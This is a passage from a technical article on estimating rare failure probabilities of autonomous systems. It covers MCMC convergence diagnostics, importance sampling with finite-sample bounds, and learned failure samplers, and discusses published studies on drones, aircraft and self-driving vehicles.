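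$W$ measures the spread within half-chains, and $B/N$ measures the spread between their means. If all the half-chains sample the same distribution, $\hat R$ is close to 1. Splitting each chain in half exposes a trend that all the chains share.

Vehtari and colleagues found that this version misses a chain that has the right mean but too little spread, and that it fails for quantities with infinite variance. They therefore replace each value of $f$ with its rank among all recorded values, and each rank with the matching quantile of a standard normal distribution, before applying the formula. They then repeat the calculation using each value's distance from the median (*folding*) and report the larger result. They accept a sample only if $\hat R$ is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is above 400.

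The old R-hat threshold of 1.1 was much too loose. In simulations with one faulty chain out of four, a threshold of 1.01 detected a shift of a third of a standard deviation, while 1.1 detected only shifts of a full standard deviation or more. With folding, 1.01 detected a chain whose standard deviation was less than three-quarters of the others', while 1.1 detected it only when it was less than a quarter.

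In the original toy problem, where failures lie above 5 and below $-5$, suppose three chains stay in the right tail and one stays in the left. $\hat R$ for $x$ is then about 27, or 1.5 after rank normalisation, and either value is a clear warning. The effective sample size calculated by Vehtari and colleagues' method also drops to about the number of modes found, here two, however long the chains are.

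But $\hat R$ describes only the quantity the user chose. It would be close to 1 for the severity $|x|$, because $|x|$ has the same distribution in both tails. An engineer should therefore compute $\hat R$ for quantities that differ between kinds of failure, such as the direction a pendulum falls.

### What changes with chains of 1,000 steps

Even if every chain has converged, the means of the half-chains differ by chance. With autocorrelation time $\tau$, each mean has a variance of about $W\tau/N$, so

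$$\hat R\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{\tau}{N}} .$$

The two thresholds are therefore consistent. Four chains with a total effective sample size of 400 have 50 per half-chain, which gives a typical $\hat R$ of $\sqrt{1+1/50} \approx 1.01$. A chain of 1,000 steps has half-chains of 500, so it typically passes only if its autocorrelation time is below about 10. Within one tail of the toy problem, the random-walk chain has an autocorrelation time of roughly 15. Its typical $\hat R$ is about 1.014, so it would often fail the test even if it were sampling that tail correctly.

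In a short run, a low $\hat R$ is weak evidence of convergence, and a value of 1.02 may mean only that the run is too short. Vehtari and colleagues note that some problems appear only in longer runs. They suggest plotting the effective sample size against the number of states sampled, because the two should grow in proportion. If the effective sample size stalls or falls, running the chains for longer is unlikely to help.

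*Nested $\hat R$* (Margossian, 2021) adapts the statistic to large numbers of short chains. It groups the chains and compares the groups' averages, which are less noisy than single-chain averages. This suits simulators that can run hundreds of copies at once, but each chain must still run long enough for the influence of its starting point to fade.

### Repeating the whole estimate

If a user repeats the entire procedure with new random numbers, the spread of the results includes errors that carry over from one level of subset simulation to the next. The error formula for a single run leaves these errors out.

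A few repeat runs give only a rough measure of how much the estimates vary. If the estimates are close to normal, a standard deviation calculated from five of them is uncertain by about 35%, and one from fifty by about 10%. The repeats also have to share the budget, so each run is smaller and more likely to miss a narrow route to the main failures.

In Breitung's example, about 62% of runs miss the route to the main failures, so five repeats would all miss it about 9% of the time. Otherwise, one or two estimates might be far above the rest. An engineer who dismissed them as outliers would discard the runs that found it.

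### A failure mode that no chain visits

Suppose the toy system fails above 5 or below $-4.5$. The upper mode has a probability of $2.9\times10^{-7}$ and the lower one $3.4\times10^{-6}$, so the lower mode accounts for 92% of the total failure probability of $3.7\times10^{-6}$. An engineer knows of a failure at 5.2 and starts four random-walk chains there, each with 2,500 steps of standard deviation 1.

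No chain leaves the upper mode. The effective sample size is around 650 and $\hat R$ is typically about 1.006, so both meet the recommended thresholds. Neither a longer burn-in nor thinning changes anything.

To turn these samples into a probability, the engineer draws 10,000 values from a normal distribution centered on 5 and applies importance weights. The result is about $2.9\times10^{-7}$ with a relative error of 2.4%. Repeated runs agree closely, but the true value is 13 times higher and far outside every interval. The estimator is unbiased only because of draws below $-4.5$ that have enormous weights, and each draw has a probability of about $10^{-21}$ of landing there.

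If even one chain had started in the lower mode, $\hat R$ for $x$ would have revealed it. The outcome therefore depends on where the chains start. If a mode attracts a share $b$ of independently chosen starting points, all $K$ starts miss it with probability $(1-b)^K$:

| Share of starts that the mode attracts | 4 starts miss it | 10 starts miss it | 30 starts miss it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | practically never |
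| 10% | 66% | 35% | 4% |
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 74% |

The share $b$ can differ greatly from the mode's share of failures. Here the lower mode holds 92% of failures but gets no starts when the engineer begins from one known failure. If the engineer draws starts from the nominal distribution and uses smoothing to lead each chain to the nearer tail, about 60% go to the lower mode. The probability that four such starts all miss it is less than 3%.

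### Choosing starting points

Finding a failure mode doesn't show how probable it is, because the number of chains in each mode depends on how the search was run. But an engineer who has a failing trajectory from each mode can use importance sampling, with a mixture centered on those trajectories, to estimate the total failure probability correctly.

Delecki and colleagues searched for starting points in their lunar lander study because they had found several isolated failure modes. For each of the 30 chains, they ran particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate trajectories moves towards the best ones found so far. With five particles and 100 iterations per chain, this took about 15,000 simulations, which is more than an entire budget of 10,000 but, judging by the published run times, less than 2% of the computing time of their HMC runs. If each search had a 5% chance of finding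 a particular mode, all 30 would still miss it about a fifth of the time.

Searches for the most likely failure also favour high density, which is different from high probability. For example, a system with fifty independent standard normal disturbances might fail if their sum divided by $\sqrt{50}$ exceeds 5 (a steady push) or if the sum of their squares exceeds 110 (strong turbulence). Turbulence causes failure about seven times as often, with a probability of $2.1\times10^{-6}$ against $2.9\times10^{-7}$. But the most likely steady-push failure has a density $e^{42.5}$ times that of the most likely turbulent failure, so a search that maximises density will return the steady push.

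More searching does not remove this preference. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) write in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that, with enough training, the best solutions from such a method are all minor variations of one optimum. They add that importance sampling concentrated on one mode tends to underestimate the failure probability.

### Starting from a failure found by reinforcement learning

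In their 2025 study, Lipkis and Agogino use reinforcement learning to find a failure from which to start MCMC. The learner chooses the disturbance at each time step. It receives rewards for choosing likely disturbances and for moving the system closer to failure, plus a bonus when the system fails. The random-walk chain starts from the best failing trajectory, $x^*$, with no burn-in.

To estimate $p$, they multiply the nominal density by $e^{c\,d(x)/\ln\theta}$, where $c$ is a scaling constant and $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. This is exponential tilting in a different notation, and it leads from the nominal distribution at $\theta=0$ to the failure distribution at $\theta=1$. They draw $\theta$ uniformly many times, run a chain from $x^*$ for each value, and average according to the identity

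$$\ln p=-E\left[\frac{c\,d(X)}{\theta\,(\ln\theta)^2}\right].$$

In the first test problem, a drone's altitude changes in each of five steps by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The drone fails if it drops more than 15 metres in total, which has a known probability of $9.85\times10^{-12}$. The learner trained for 100,000 episodes, and the estimate then used 10,000 values of $\theta$ with 1,000 MCMC steps each.

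The estimate of $\ln p$ was $-25.48$ with a standard error of 0.575, against a true value of $-25.34$. The 95% interval for $p$ therefore runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. The estimate used ten million simulations, which is far fewer than the some 300 billion that direct Monte Carlo would need for similar precision, but a thousand times more than a budget of 10,000.

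Lipkis and Agogino repeated the estimate with 1,000 random seeds. On average, the estimates of $\ln p$ were 0.695 standard errors too high. If the errors are roughly normal, as they appear to be in the histogram, the nominal 95% intervals cover the true value about 89% of the time. Overestimating a failure probability is safer than underestimating it, but Lipkis and Agogino can't explain the bias and call for further study.

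The learned start may cause part of the bias. At small $\theta$, the chain should sample nearly normal flights, so a failing trajectory is a very poor place to start. The chain's first states have distances close to zero, which lowers the average distance and raises the estimate of $p$. If this affects ten of every 1,000 states, it raises $\ln p$ by about 1% of 25.3, or 0.25, compared with an average bias of about 0.4 if 0.575 is a typical standard error. An engineer could test this explanation without new simulations by discarding the first 100 states of each chain.

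Choosing $\theta$ uniformly also gives each draw's contribution to the estimate infinite variance, because the factor $1/(\theta(\ln\theta)^2)$ grows so fast near zero. The usual theory behind the standard error therefore doesn't apply. About one run in a hundred includes a $\theta$ below $10^{-6}$, and that one draw moves the estimate of $\ln p$ by roughly 0.5 or more.

In the second test problem, a drone with a sign error in its controller hovers at the center of a square. The error leaves diagonal corridors in which the controller makes no correction, so gusts can carry the drone out of bounds. Ten million MCMC steps produced many failures along these corridors, while an equal number of direct simulations produced none. Lipkis and Agogino give no failure probability for this problem.

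They report that asymmetries from the learned policy gradually faded but were still visible in the MCMC samples. The noise, the controller and the square are all symmetric, so a drone that starts at the center should fail equally often along each corridor. The remaining asymmetry shows that the samples still depended on the learned initialization. Checking samples against a known symmetry is useful and requires no additional simulations.

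In the example with failures above 5 or below $-4.5$, starting every chain in the upper mode would also distort this estimate, though by less than a factor of 13. At small $\theta$ the chains move freely between the two sides, so the lower mode still affects part of the calculation. If the chains stop crossing when the tilt $-c/\ln\theta$ reaches 3, the estimate is about 2.4 times too low.

### Testing against a known probability

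Testing a method on a problem with a known answer can expose errors that don't show up in the chains' own output. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* compares its samples with failures from long runs of direct Monte Carlo. But a method that succeeds on a simple test problem may still miss failure modes in another system.

An engineer can run a more relevant test on the real system by broadening the definition of failure until direct Monte Carlo is practical. In the toy problem with failures above 5 or below $-4.5$, counting every run with a distance to failure of at most 2 as a failure moves the limits to 3 and $-2.5$. The failure probability is then 0.76%. A thousand direct simulations produce seven or eight such failures on average, and the chance that none comes from the lower side is only about 0.2%. Comparing these failures with samples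 from chains started in the upper mode would reveal that the chains had missed the lower mode.

This works when severe failures have milder versions, but it can miss abrupt failures, such as the undetected pedestrian described earlier. The relative sizes of the modes also change with the limits. In this example, the lower mode's share rises from 82% to 92% as the limits return to their original values.

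### Unbiased estimates from coupled chains

Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2017), in *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings*, remove the bias from the starting point without having to know how fast the chain mixes. They run two chains, $X$ and $Y$, with the same kernel:

1. Draw both starting points from the same distribution and move $X$ one step ahead.
2. Draw a proposal for each chain. Each proposal has its usual distribution, but the joint draw makes the two identical as often as possible.
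3. Use the same random number for both acceptance tests.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $X_T=Y_{T-1}$ at some *meeting time* $T$. From then on, the chains make identical moves.

For any chosen step $k$, the estimate is

$$H_k=f(X_k)+\sum_{t=k+1}^{T-1}\big(f(X_t)-f(Y_{t-1})\big) .$$

The remaining bias of $f(X_k)$ equals the sum of all later changes in the mean of $f(X_t)$. Since $Y_{t-1}$ has the same distribution as $X_{t-1}$, each difference in the sum estimates one of these changes without bias. After the chains meet, the differences are zero, so the sum ends. Averaging $H_k$ over all steps from $k$ to $m$ reduces the variance. Computing this average takes about as much work as $2(T-1)+\max(1,m+1-T)$ steps of an ordinary chain.

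The method is unbiased if the chance that the chains have not yet met shrinks at least geometrically and $f$ meets a moment condition. Its confidence intervals rely on many independent pairs of chains, so they are not guaranteed to be valid for a finite number of pairs. The chains can also take a long time to meet. In tests on normal targets, the average meeting time grew roughly exponentially with the dimension under the basic coupling, but almost linearly under a reflection-based coupling. *Couplings for Multinomial Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2021) develops couplings for gradient-based chains.

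Jacob and colleagues also show how the method fails when the chains miss a mode. Their target has two equal normal peaks at $-4$ and 4, and they estimate the probability of a value above 3, which is 0.421. With steps of standard deviation 3 and widely spread starts, pairs of chains met after 20 steps on average. A setting with 1.3 times the inefficiency of ordinary MCMC used about 2,000 steps per pair, so 10,000 steps would allow about five pairs.

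With steps of standard deviation 1 and starting points close to 10, nearly all chains went to the peak at 4 and met there after nine steps on average. A thousand pairs gave a 95% interval of 0.799 to 0.816. Another 9,000 pairs gave an interval from $-0.353$ to 1.595, because in a few pairs one chain had jumped to the other peak before the two met. The first interval was narrow and wrong, and only much more sampling exposed the problem. Spreading the starting points widely instead raised the average meeting time to 769 steps, which was a clear warning.

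In principle, coupled chains can also give an unbiased estimate of $p$. An engineer could fix the levels of subset simulation in advance, estimate each conditional probability with its own independent pair of chains, and multiply the results. At 2,000 steps per pair, a single product with five conditional levels would use the whole budget of 10,000 simulations, leaving none for the direct simulations at the first level. The product could also be negative, because $H_k$ can take values outside the range of $f$.

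## Which alternatives come with guarantees at finite sample sizes?

Independent simulations avoid the problem of mixing because no run depends on the one before it. They allow confidence intervals that are valid at finite sample sizes, even if the engineer knows nothing about where the system fails. But it is hard to get the upper limit of such an interval down to the failure probabilities that matter with the simulations available.

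### The exact binomial interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, is valid for any number $N$ of direct simulations because it uses the binomial distribution of the number of failures $k$ instead of a normal approximation. Its 95% upper bound is the largest failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur at least 5% of the time.

With no failures in $N$ simulations, the 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is the solution of $(1-p)^N = 0.05$, which is very nearly $3/N$. One failure raises the bound to $4.7/N$, and two raise it to $6.3/N$. Ten thousand simulations without a failure therefore show only that $p$ is below $3\times10^{-4}$. Showing that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$ takes 3 million simulations if none fail and 4.7 million if one does.

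The engineer has to fix the number of simulations in advance and report the result whatever it is. If $p$ is exactly $10^{-6}$, a campaign of 3 million simulations has no failures 5% of the time. An engineer who repeats the campaign until one has no failures, and reports only that one, has a 40% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

### Importance sampling and its hidden errors

For a proposal density $q$ that favors failures, the importance sampling estimate is the average of the weighted outcomes:

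$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{d(x_i)=0\},\qquad w(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)}{q(x)} .$$

The average of each term under $q$ is the integral of $q$ times $\pi_0/q$ over the failing trajectories. The $q$'s cancel and leave $p$, so the estimate is unbiased for every $N$, as long as $q$ is positive at every failing trajectory that can occur.

Averaging the squared terms in the same way gives the relative error,

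$$\sqrt{\frac1N\left(\frac{E_\pi[w]}{p}-1\right)} ,$$

where $E_\pi[w]$ is the average weight under the failure distribution. Setting every weight to 1 recovers the formula for direct Monte Carlo. For the toy problem with failures beyond 5 and $-5$, a proposal that draws half its samples from a normal distribution around each threshold has a relative error of 2.4% with 10,000 simulations. Direct Monte Carlo would have an error of about 1,300%.

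But the engineer has to estimate $E_\pi[w]$ from the failures in the sample. The average depends most on failures that $q$ rarely produces, because their weights are the largest, and the sample may contain none of them. This is why the previous section's proposal centered on only one of two modes had an estimated error of 2.4% even though its estimate was 13 times too low.

*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis, shows that roughly $e^D$ draws are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling, provided that $\log(\pi/q)$ does not vary too much between failures. Here $\pi$ is the failure distribution, $q$ is the distribution the draws come from, and $D$ is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average of $\log(\pi/q)$ under $\pi$. Drawing from the nominal distribution gives $D = \log(1/p)$, so the toy problem needs about $1/p$, or 1.7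 million, draws. With the two-sided proposal, $e^D$ is about five.

Because $D$ adds up over dimensions, small errors in a proposal become serious when trajectories are long. Suppose the target is standard normal in 202 dimensions and the proposal's standard deviation is 20% too small in each. Then $e^D$ is about 125,000, and it exceeds $10^{14}$ if the standard deviation is 30% too small. With too few draws, the estimate usually comes out low, because the sample lacks the rare draws with large weights.

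### What happens with learned proposals

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) gives clear evidence of this problem. It compares two kinds of mixtures of eight normal distributions, one with a full covariance matrix for each component and the other with a low-rank covariance, which has a few learned directions of variation plus equal noise in all directions.

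They fitted each kind of mixture in two ways. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits the mixture to the 20% of samples closest to failure. Sequential importance sampling moves the samples towards failure with MCMC before fitting. The table gives the average error of the estimated failure probability over 50 trials and the spread between trials. The last column gives the relative error that direct Monte Carlo would have with as many simulations as the low-rank cross-entropy method used.

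| Problem | Cross-entropy, low-rank | Cross-entropy, full | MCMC-based, low-rank | MCMC-based, full | Direct Monte Carlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four failure regions, 40 inputs | −2% ± 2% | −99.7% ± 0.6% | −4% ± 10% | −5% ± 59% | 19% |
| Oscillator, 200 inputs | 0% ± 3% | −99.9% ± 0.0% | 0% ± 8% | −99.9% ± 0.1% | 19% |
| F-16 ground avoidance, 202 inputs | −49% ± 62% | −99.9% ± 0.0% | −64% ± 21% | −99.8% ± 0.0% | 15% |

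On the oscillator, the low-rank cross-entropy method used 30,000 simulations, and direct Monte Carlo would need about 36 times as many for the same accuracy. The MCMC-based version used 139,000 simulations and was less accurate. Kruse and colleagues think it is slower because MCMC moves the samples only gradually.

On the F-16, every learned proposal did worse than direct Monte Carlo would have. The failure probability is $6\times10^{-4}$, so direct Monte Carlo would have produced about 42 failures with the 69,000 simulations that the low-rank cross-entropy method used. Kruse and colleagues report that the full-covariance mixtures produced only aerodynamic stalls, while the low-rank ones also produced collisions with the ground. Repeating the full-covariance runs would not have exposed the error, because nearly all the trials returned about a thousandth of the true value.

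Missed modes can't explain all of these errors, so the mixtures must also have fitted badly within the regions they covered. The four regions in the first problem are equally likely, so a proposal that missed three of them but covered the fourth well would give an estimate 75% too low, not 99.7%. In 202 dimensions, a full covariance matrix has 20,503 free entries, and 2,000 samples split evenly between eight components leave 250 for each matrix.

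### Concentration bounds for weighted samples

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that remains valid even when the proposal is poor. The binomial calculation doesn't apply to weighted samples, because each one contributes a weight instead of simply 0 or 1. They therefore limit the size of the weights by drawing from a *defensive mixture*:

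$$q(x)=\alpha\,s(x)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(x) .$$

A share $\alpha$ of the draws comes from a density $s$ aimed at failures, and the rest come from the nominal distribution. No weight can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. Let $\hat V$ be the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$p\le \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)} .$$

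This is an *empirical Bernstein inequality*, which uses the sample variance instead of the unknown true variance. The last term accounts for the possibility that the sample variance is too low because rare, heavily weighted failures are missing from the sample. The bound requires independent draws from a proposal fixed in advance, and densities $s$ and $\pi_0$ that the engineer can evaluate.

For a drone controller with a failure probability of about 0.0137, Dietrich and colleagues used a million draws, $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$. Their bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from the exact binomial method. The million draws exclude the simulations they used to learn where the drone fails.

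They also tested a car that must brake behind another, where $p$ was 0.00845. As they added simulations, the gap between their bound and the true value shrank roughly as $1/N$, while the gap for the binomial bound shrank only as $1/\sqrt N$. The faster rate can't continue forever, because the nominal share of the mixture keeps the variance above zero. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 95% confidence and a perfect $s$, the variance term would exceed the last term at about 570,000 draws.

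For rarer failures, the last term limits how small the bound can get. At 95% confidence it is about $8.6W/N$, and $W$ is always above 1, so the bound could not fall below $8.6/N$ even if $s$ matched the failure distribution exactly. That is nearly three times the bound that direct Monte Carlo gives when no run fails. Showing that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$ this way would take more than 8.6 million simulations.

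### Finding failures with MCMC, then estimating with fresh draws

An engineer can combine MCMC with independent sampling in two stages:

1. Use part of the budget to find failures with MCMC, from as many different starting points as possible.
2. Fit a density $s$ to those failures and form the defensive mixture $q$.
3. Fix $q$, and do not change it after seeing any later result.
4. Draw new independent trajectories from $q$, simulate them, and compute the estimate and the bound from these alone.

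The first stage may use any method, including chains that have not mixed, because it affects the second stage only through the choice of $q$, and the second-stage formulas hold for any fixed $q$.

The table compares two outcomes of the first stage for the toy system that fails above 5 or below $-4.5$, with a failure probability of $3.7\times10^{-6}$. In both cases, 8,000 simulations remain for the second stage, which uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and one normal distribution around the threshold of each mode found.

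| | MCMC found both modes | MCMC found only the upper mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical estimate | $3.7\times10^{-6}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| Typical estimated relative error | 5% | 4% |
| Campaigns whose usual 95% interval contains $p$ | about 95% | about 1% |
| Finite-sample valid 95% upper bound | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |

The estimate in the last column is still unbiased. In about one campaign out of 74, a draw from the nominal distribution lands in the lower mode and raises the estimate to $2.5\times10^{-4}$. On average, these high estimates offset the low ones.

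The estimate therefore stays unbiased and the concentration bound stays valid even after a poor first stage. Since no weight exceeds $W$, the variance is also never higher than that of direct Monte Carlo with $N/W$ simulations, or 4,000 in this example. But the estimate may then be imprecise, and neither its estimated error nor the usual interval can be trusted.

These guarantees depend on the nominal share of the mixture. Dietrich and colleagues make $s$ uniform over a learned region, and on the drone that region did not contain every failure. If they had drawn only from $s$, they could not have sampled the failures outside it, and the estimate would have been biased however many draws they took.

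### Why a better inequality would not help much

The upper bound of 0.0022 is about 600 times the true value, even when the first stage succeeds. A sharper inequality could lower the bound somewhat, but no method can bring it close to $10^{-6}$ with 10,000 simulations without making assumptions about the system.

To see this, we can divide the disturbance trajectories into a million regions, each with a nominal probability of $10^{-6}$. A campaign of ten thousand simulations can enter at most 1% of them. So for any method, adaptive or not, if the system never fails, there is some region that the method enters in at most 1% of campaigns. We can then compare this system with one that fails throughout that region and behaves identically everywhere else.

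The two systems give the same results unless a simulation enters the region. On the second system, a valid 95% bound may fall below $10^{-6}$ in at most 5% of campaigns. On the first, the bound can therefore fall below $10^{-6}$ in at most 6% of campaigns, even though that system is safe. Measuring the distance to failure doesn't change this, because the distance is the same for both systems on every trajectory outside the region.

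By the same argument, a valid method needs at least 950,000 simulations to always report a bound below $10^{-6}$ for a perfectly safe system. Direct Monte Carlo needs about 3 million, so it is within a factor of about three of the best possible. A validation campaign of a few thousand simulations can get a much smaller bound only by ruling out some systems in advance.

### Certified upper bounds from known structure

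One useful assumption is that larger disturbances are never safer, meaning that if a trajectory fails, so does every trajectory in which each component is at least as large. A single safe simulation then proves that every trajectory in which no component is larger is also safe. With two independent standard normal disturbances, a safe run at $(5,5)$ means that failure is possible only when at least one disturbance exceeds 5. This has probability $5.7\times10^{-7}$, so one simulation is enough to show that $p<10^{-6}$.

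The Deep-PrAE method, described in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (Arief, 2025), uses this idea. It learns the failure region from simulations and then enlarges it to an *outer approximation*, a region meant to contain every failure. The probability of this larger region is an upper bound on $p$, and importance sampling can estimate it efficiently. Arief describes enlarging the region either by relying on the assumption above or by adjusting the decision threshold of the neural network that separates failures from safe runs.

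Adjusting the threshold requires no assumption about larger disturbances, but an engineer can check the result only against failures already found, so an undiscovered failure mode may still lie outside the region. Arief lists the difficulty of guaranteeing an outer approximation as a limitation, and says that adjusting the threshold gives loose bounds in higher dimensions. He recommends the method when an upper bound is enough, but not when the engineer needs an accurate estimate.

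Assuming that larger disturbances are never safer is also ineffective in high dimensions. For example, the system with fifty standard normal disturbances that fails when their sum divided by $\sqrt{50}$ exceeds 5 satisfies this assumption. But the most informative safe run has every component just below 0.71, and the trajectories it proves safe have a total probability of only about one in a million. Ten thousand safe runs can therefore rule out at most about 1% of the nominal probability, so the certified upper bound on the failure probability would still be about 99%.

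Many systems don't satisfy the assumption. A large steering error to the left or right may take a car out of its lane, and a second error can cancel the first.

### Diffusion models that find failures

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples through a series of small denoising steps. In each round, the engineer simulates the model's samples, keeps those closest to failure, and retrains the model on them.

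*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests this method on a commercial self-driving truck system. In the simulation, a car cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. After 1,000 training simulations, the model produced nine collisions in 300 test runs, while direct Monte Carlo produced none in 2,000.

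*Adaptive stress testing*, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the noise, caused collisions in about 95% of 300 runs, but the noise was far less probable and the failures tended to follow a single pattern. Each collision cost about 2 cents in computing, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion model.

Neither method estimates the failure probability. The only direct evidence about it comes from the 2,000 safe runs, which give an exact 95% upper bound of 0.15%. This bound holds only for the assumed noise, which Warner and colleagues chose as an upper limit on what a sensor meeting its requirements would produce.

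In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) ran direct Monte Carlo on a computer cluster for three weeks, which gave them enough simulations to check how well a diffusion model represents true failures. In their scenario, a car crosses an intersection while another vehicle approaches from one of four directions. They trained a separate model for each direction. The last column gives the share of true failures that had at least one generated sample nearby.

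| Other vehicle comes from | Direct simulations | Failure probability | Generated samples that fail | True failures covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South | 707 million | $1.5\times10^{-6}$ | 21% | 80% |
| West | 50 million | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.9% | 43% |
| East | 11 million | $9.2\times10^{-5}$ | 1.6% | 78% |
| North | 2.5 million | $7.6\times10^{-4}$ | 0.5% | 90% |

The model for the south needed about five rounds of training. Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm as running 256 simulations per round, so this comes to roughly 1,500 simulations including the initial ones. That is far fewer than the roughly 688,000 that direct Monte Carlo needed for each failure. But the share of generated samples that fail was highest where failures were rarest and lowest where they were most common, so an engineer can't use that share to rank the scenarios by risk.

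To estimate $p$ from these samples by importance sampling, an engineer would need the model's density at each one. A normal mixture has a formula for its density, but a diffusion model's density is an integral over all the denoising paths that could have produced the sample. It is simpler to fit a mixture to the generated failures and use it as $s$ in the two-stage design. In the west, that mixture might miss much of the failure region, since more than half of the true failures had no generated sample nearby.

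Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and the resulting system behavior. They guide its samples by exponential tilting, using a learned score that predicts how close each sample is to failure, and simulate only selected candidates. Their goal is to find one violation of a requirement, so they report success rates rather than failure probabilities.

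The experiments compared DiffTilt with FReaK, a leading method for the same task. On each of six tractor-trailer problems, DiffTilt succeeded in all ten runs, after 20 to 56 simulations on average. FReaK succeeded in every run on two of the problems, but in only one to eight of the ten runs on the other four. On a car's automatic transmission, FReaK found violations of all ten requirements in every run, while DiffTilt never found violations of three of them. Two of those three concern gear changes, where many different inputs get the same score, so the scores don't guide the search.

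In one car-following problem, DiffTilt needed 10 to 18 simulations and FReaK about 110, but DiffTilt's count leaves out the 4,000 pairs used to train its model. If each training pair also takes a simulation, DiffTilt saves simulations only when the engineer reuses the model for many requirements.

Khandait and colleagues prove that tilting increases the share of failures under the learned model if failing samples tend to get higher scores than safe ones. They note that the learned model may differ from the true distribution and that stronger tilting can magnify the difference. Their theorem therefore doesn't bound the real system's failure probability.

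### Estimating the probability from a surrogate

Bayesian safety validation, developed by Moss and colleagues, finds failures and estimates their probability with very few simulations. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. In each round, it simulates three new inputs: one where the prediction is uncertain, one near the predicted failure boundary, and one from the predicted failure region.

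On three test problems with two inputs each, 999 simulations gave errors of 0.1% to 0.7%. Exploration was essential in a problem with two separate failure regions, where 90 simulations gave an error of 3.6% using all three rules, but 94% when run only near the predicted boundary.

Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network failed on 571 of 999 simulated images. The estimated failure probability was 0.58%, so direct Monte Carlo would have produced about six failures in the same number of images.

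For a deterministic system like this one, the estimate comes from the Gaussian process rather than directly from the simulated outcomes. Moss and colleagues evaluate its predictions on a grid of 250,000 points and add up the nominal probability of the predicted failures. This leaves almost no sampling error, but each wrongly predicted region adds an error equal to its nominal probability, and no interval accounts for that error. At a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, an error of at most 10% would require the total nominal probabilities of wrongly predicted failures and wrongly predicted safe inputs to differ by at most $10^{-7}$. A grid is also impossible for a disturbance trajectory with fifty components.

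An engineer could check the runway estimate with fresh simulations. A thousand direct runs with six failures would give an exact two-sided 95% interval from 0.22% to 1.3%. The engineer could instead use the predicted failure region as $s$ in a defensive mixture with $\alpha = 0.5$. If the prediction is right, a thousand draws would estimate $p$ with a relative error of about 3%, compared with 41% for direct Monte Carlo. But the one-sided 95% upper bound from the concentration inequality would be about 2.4%, twice the 1.2% that the exact binomial method gives for the direct runs.
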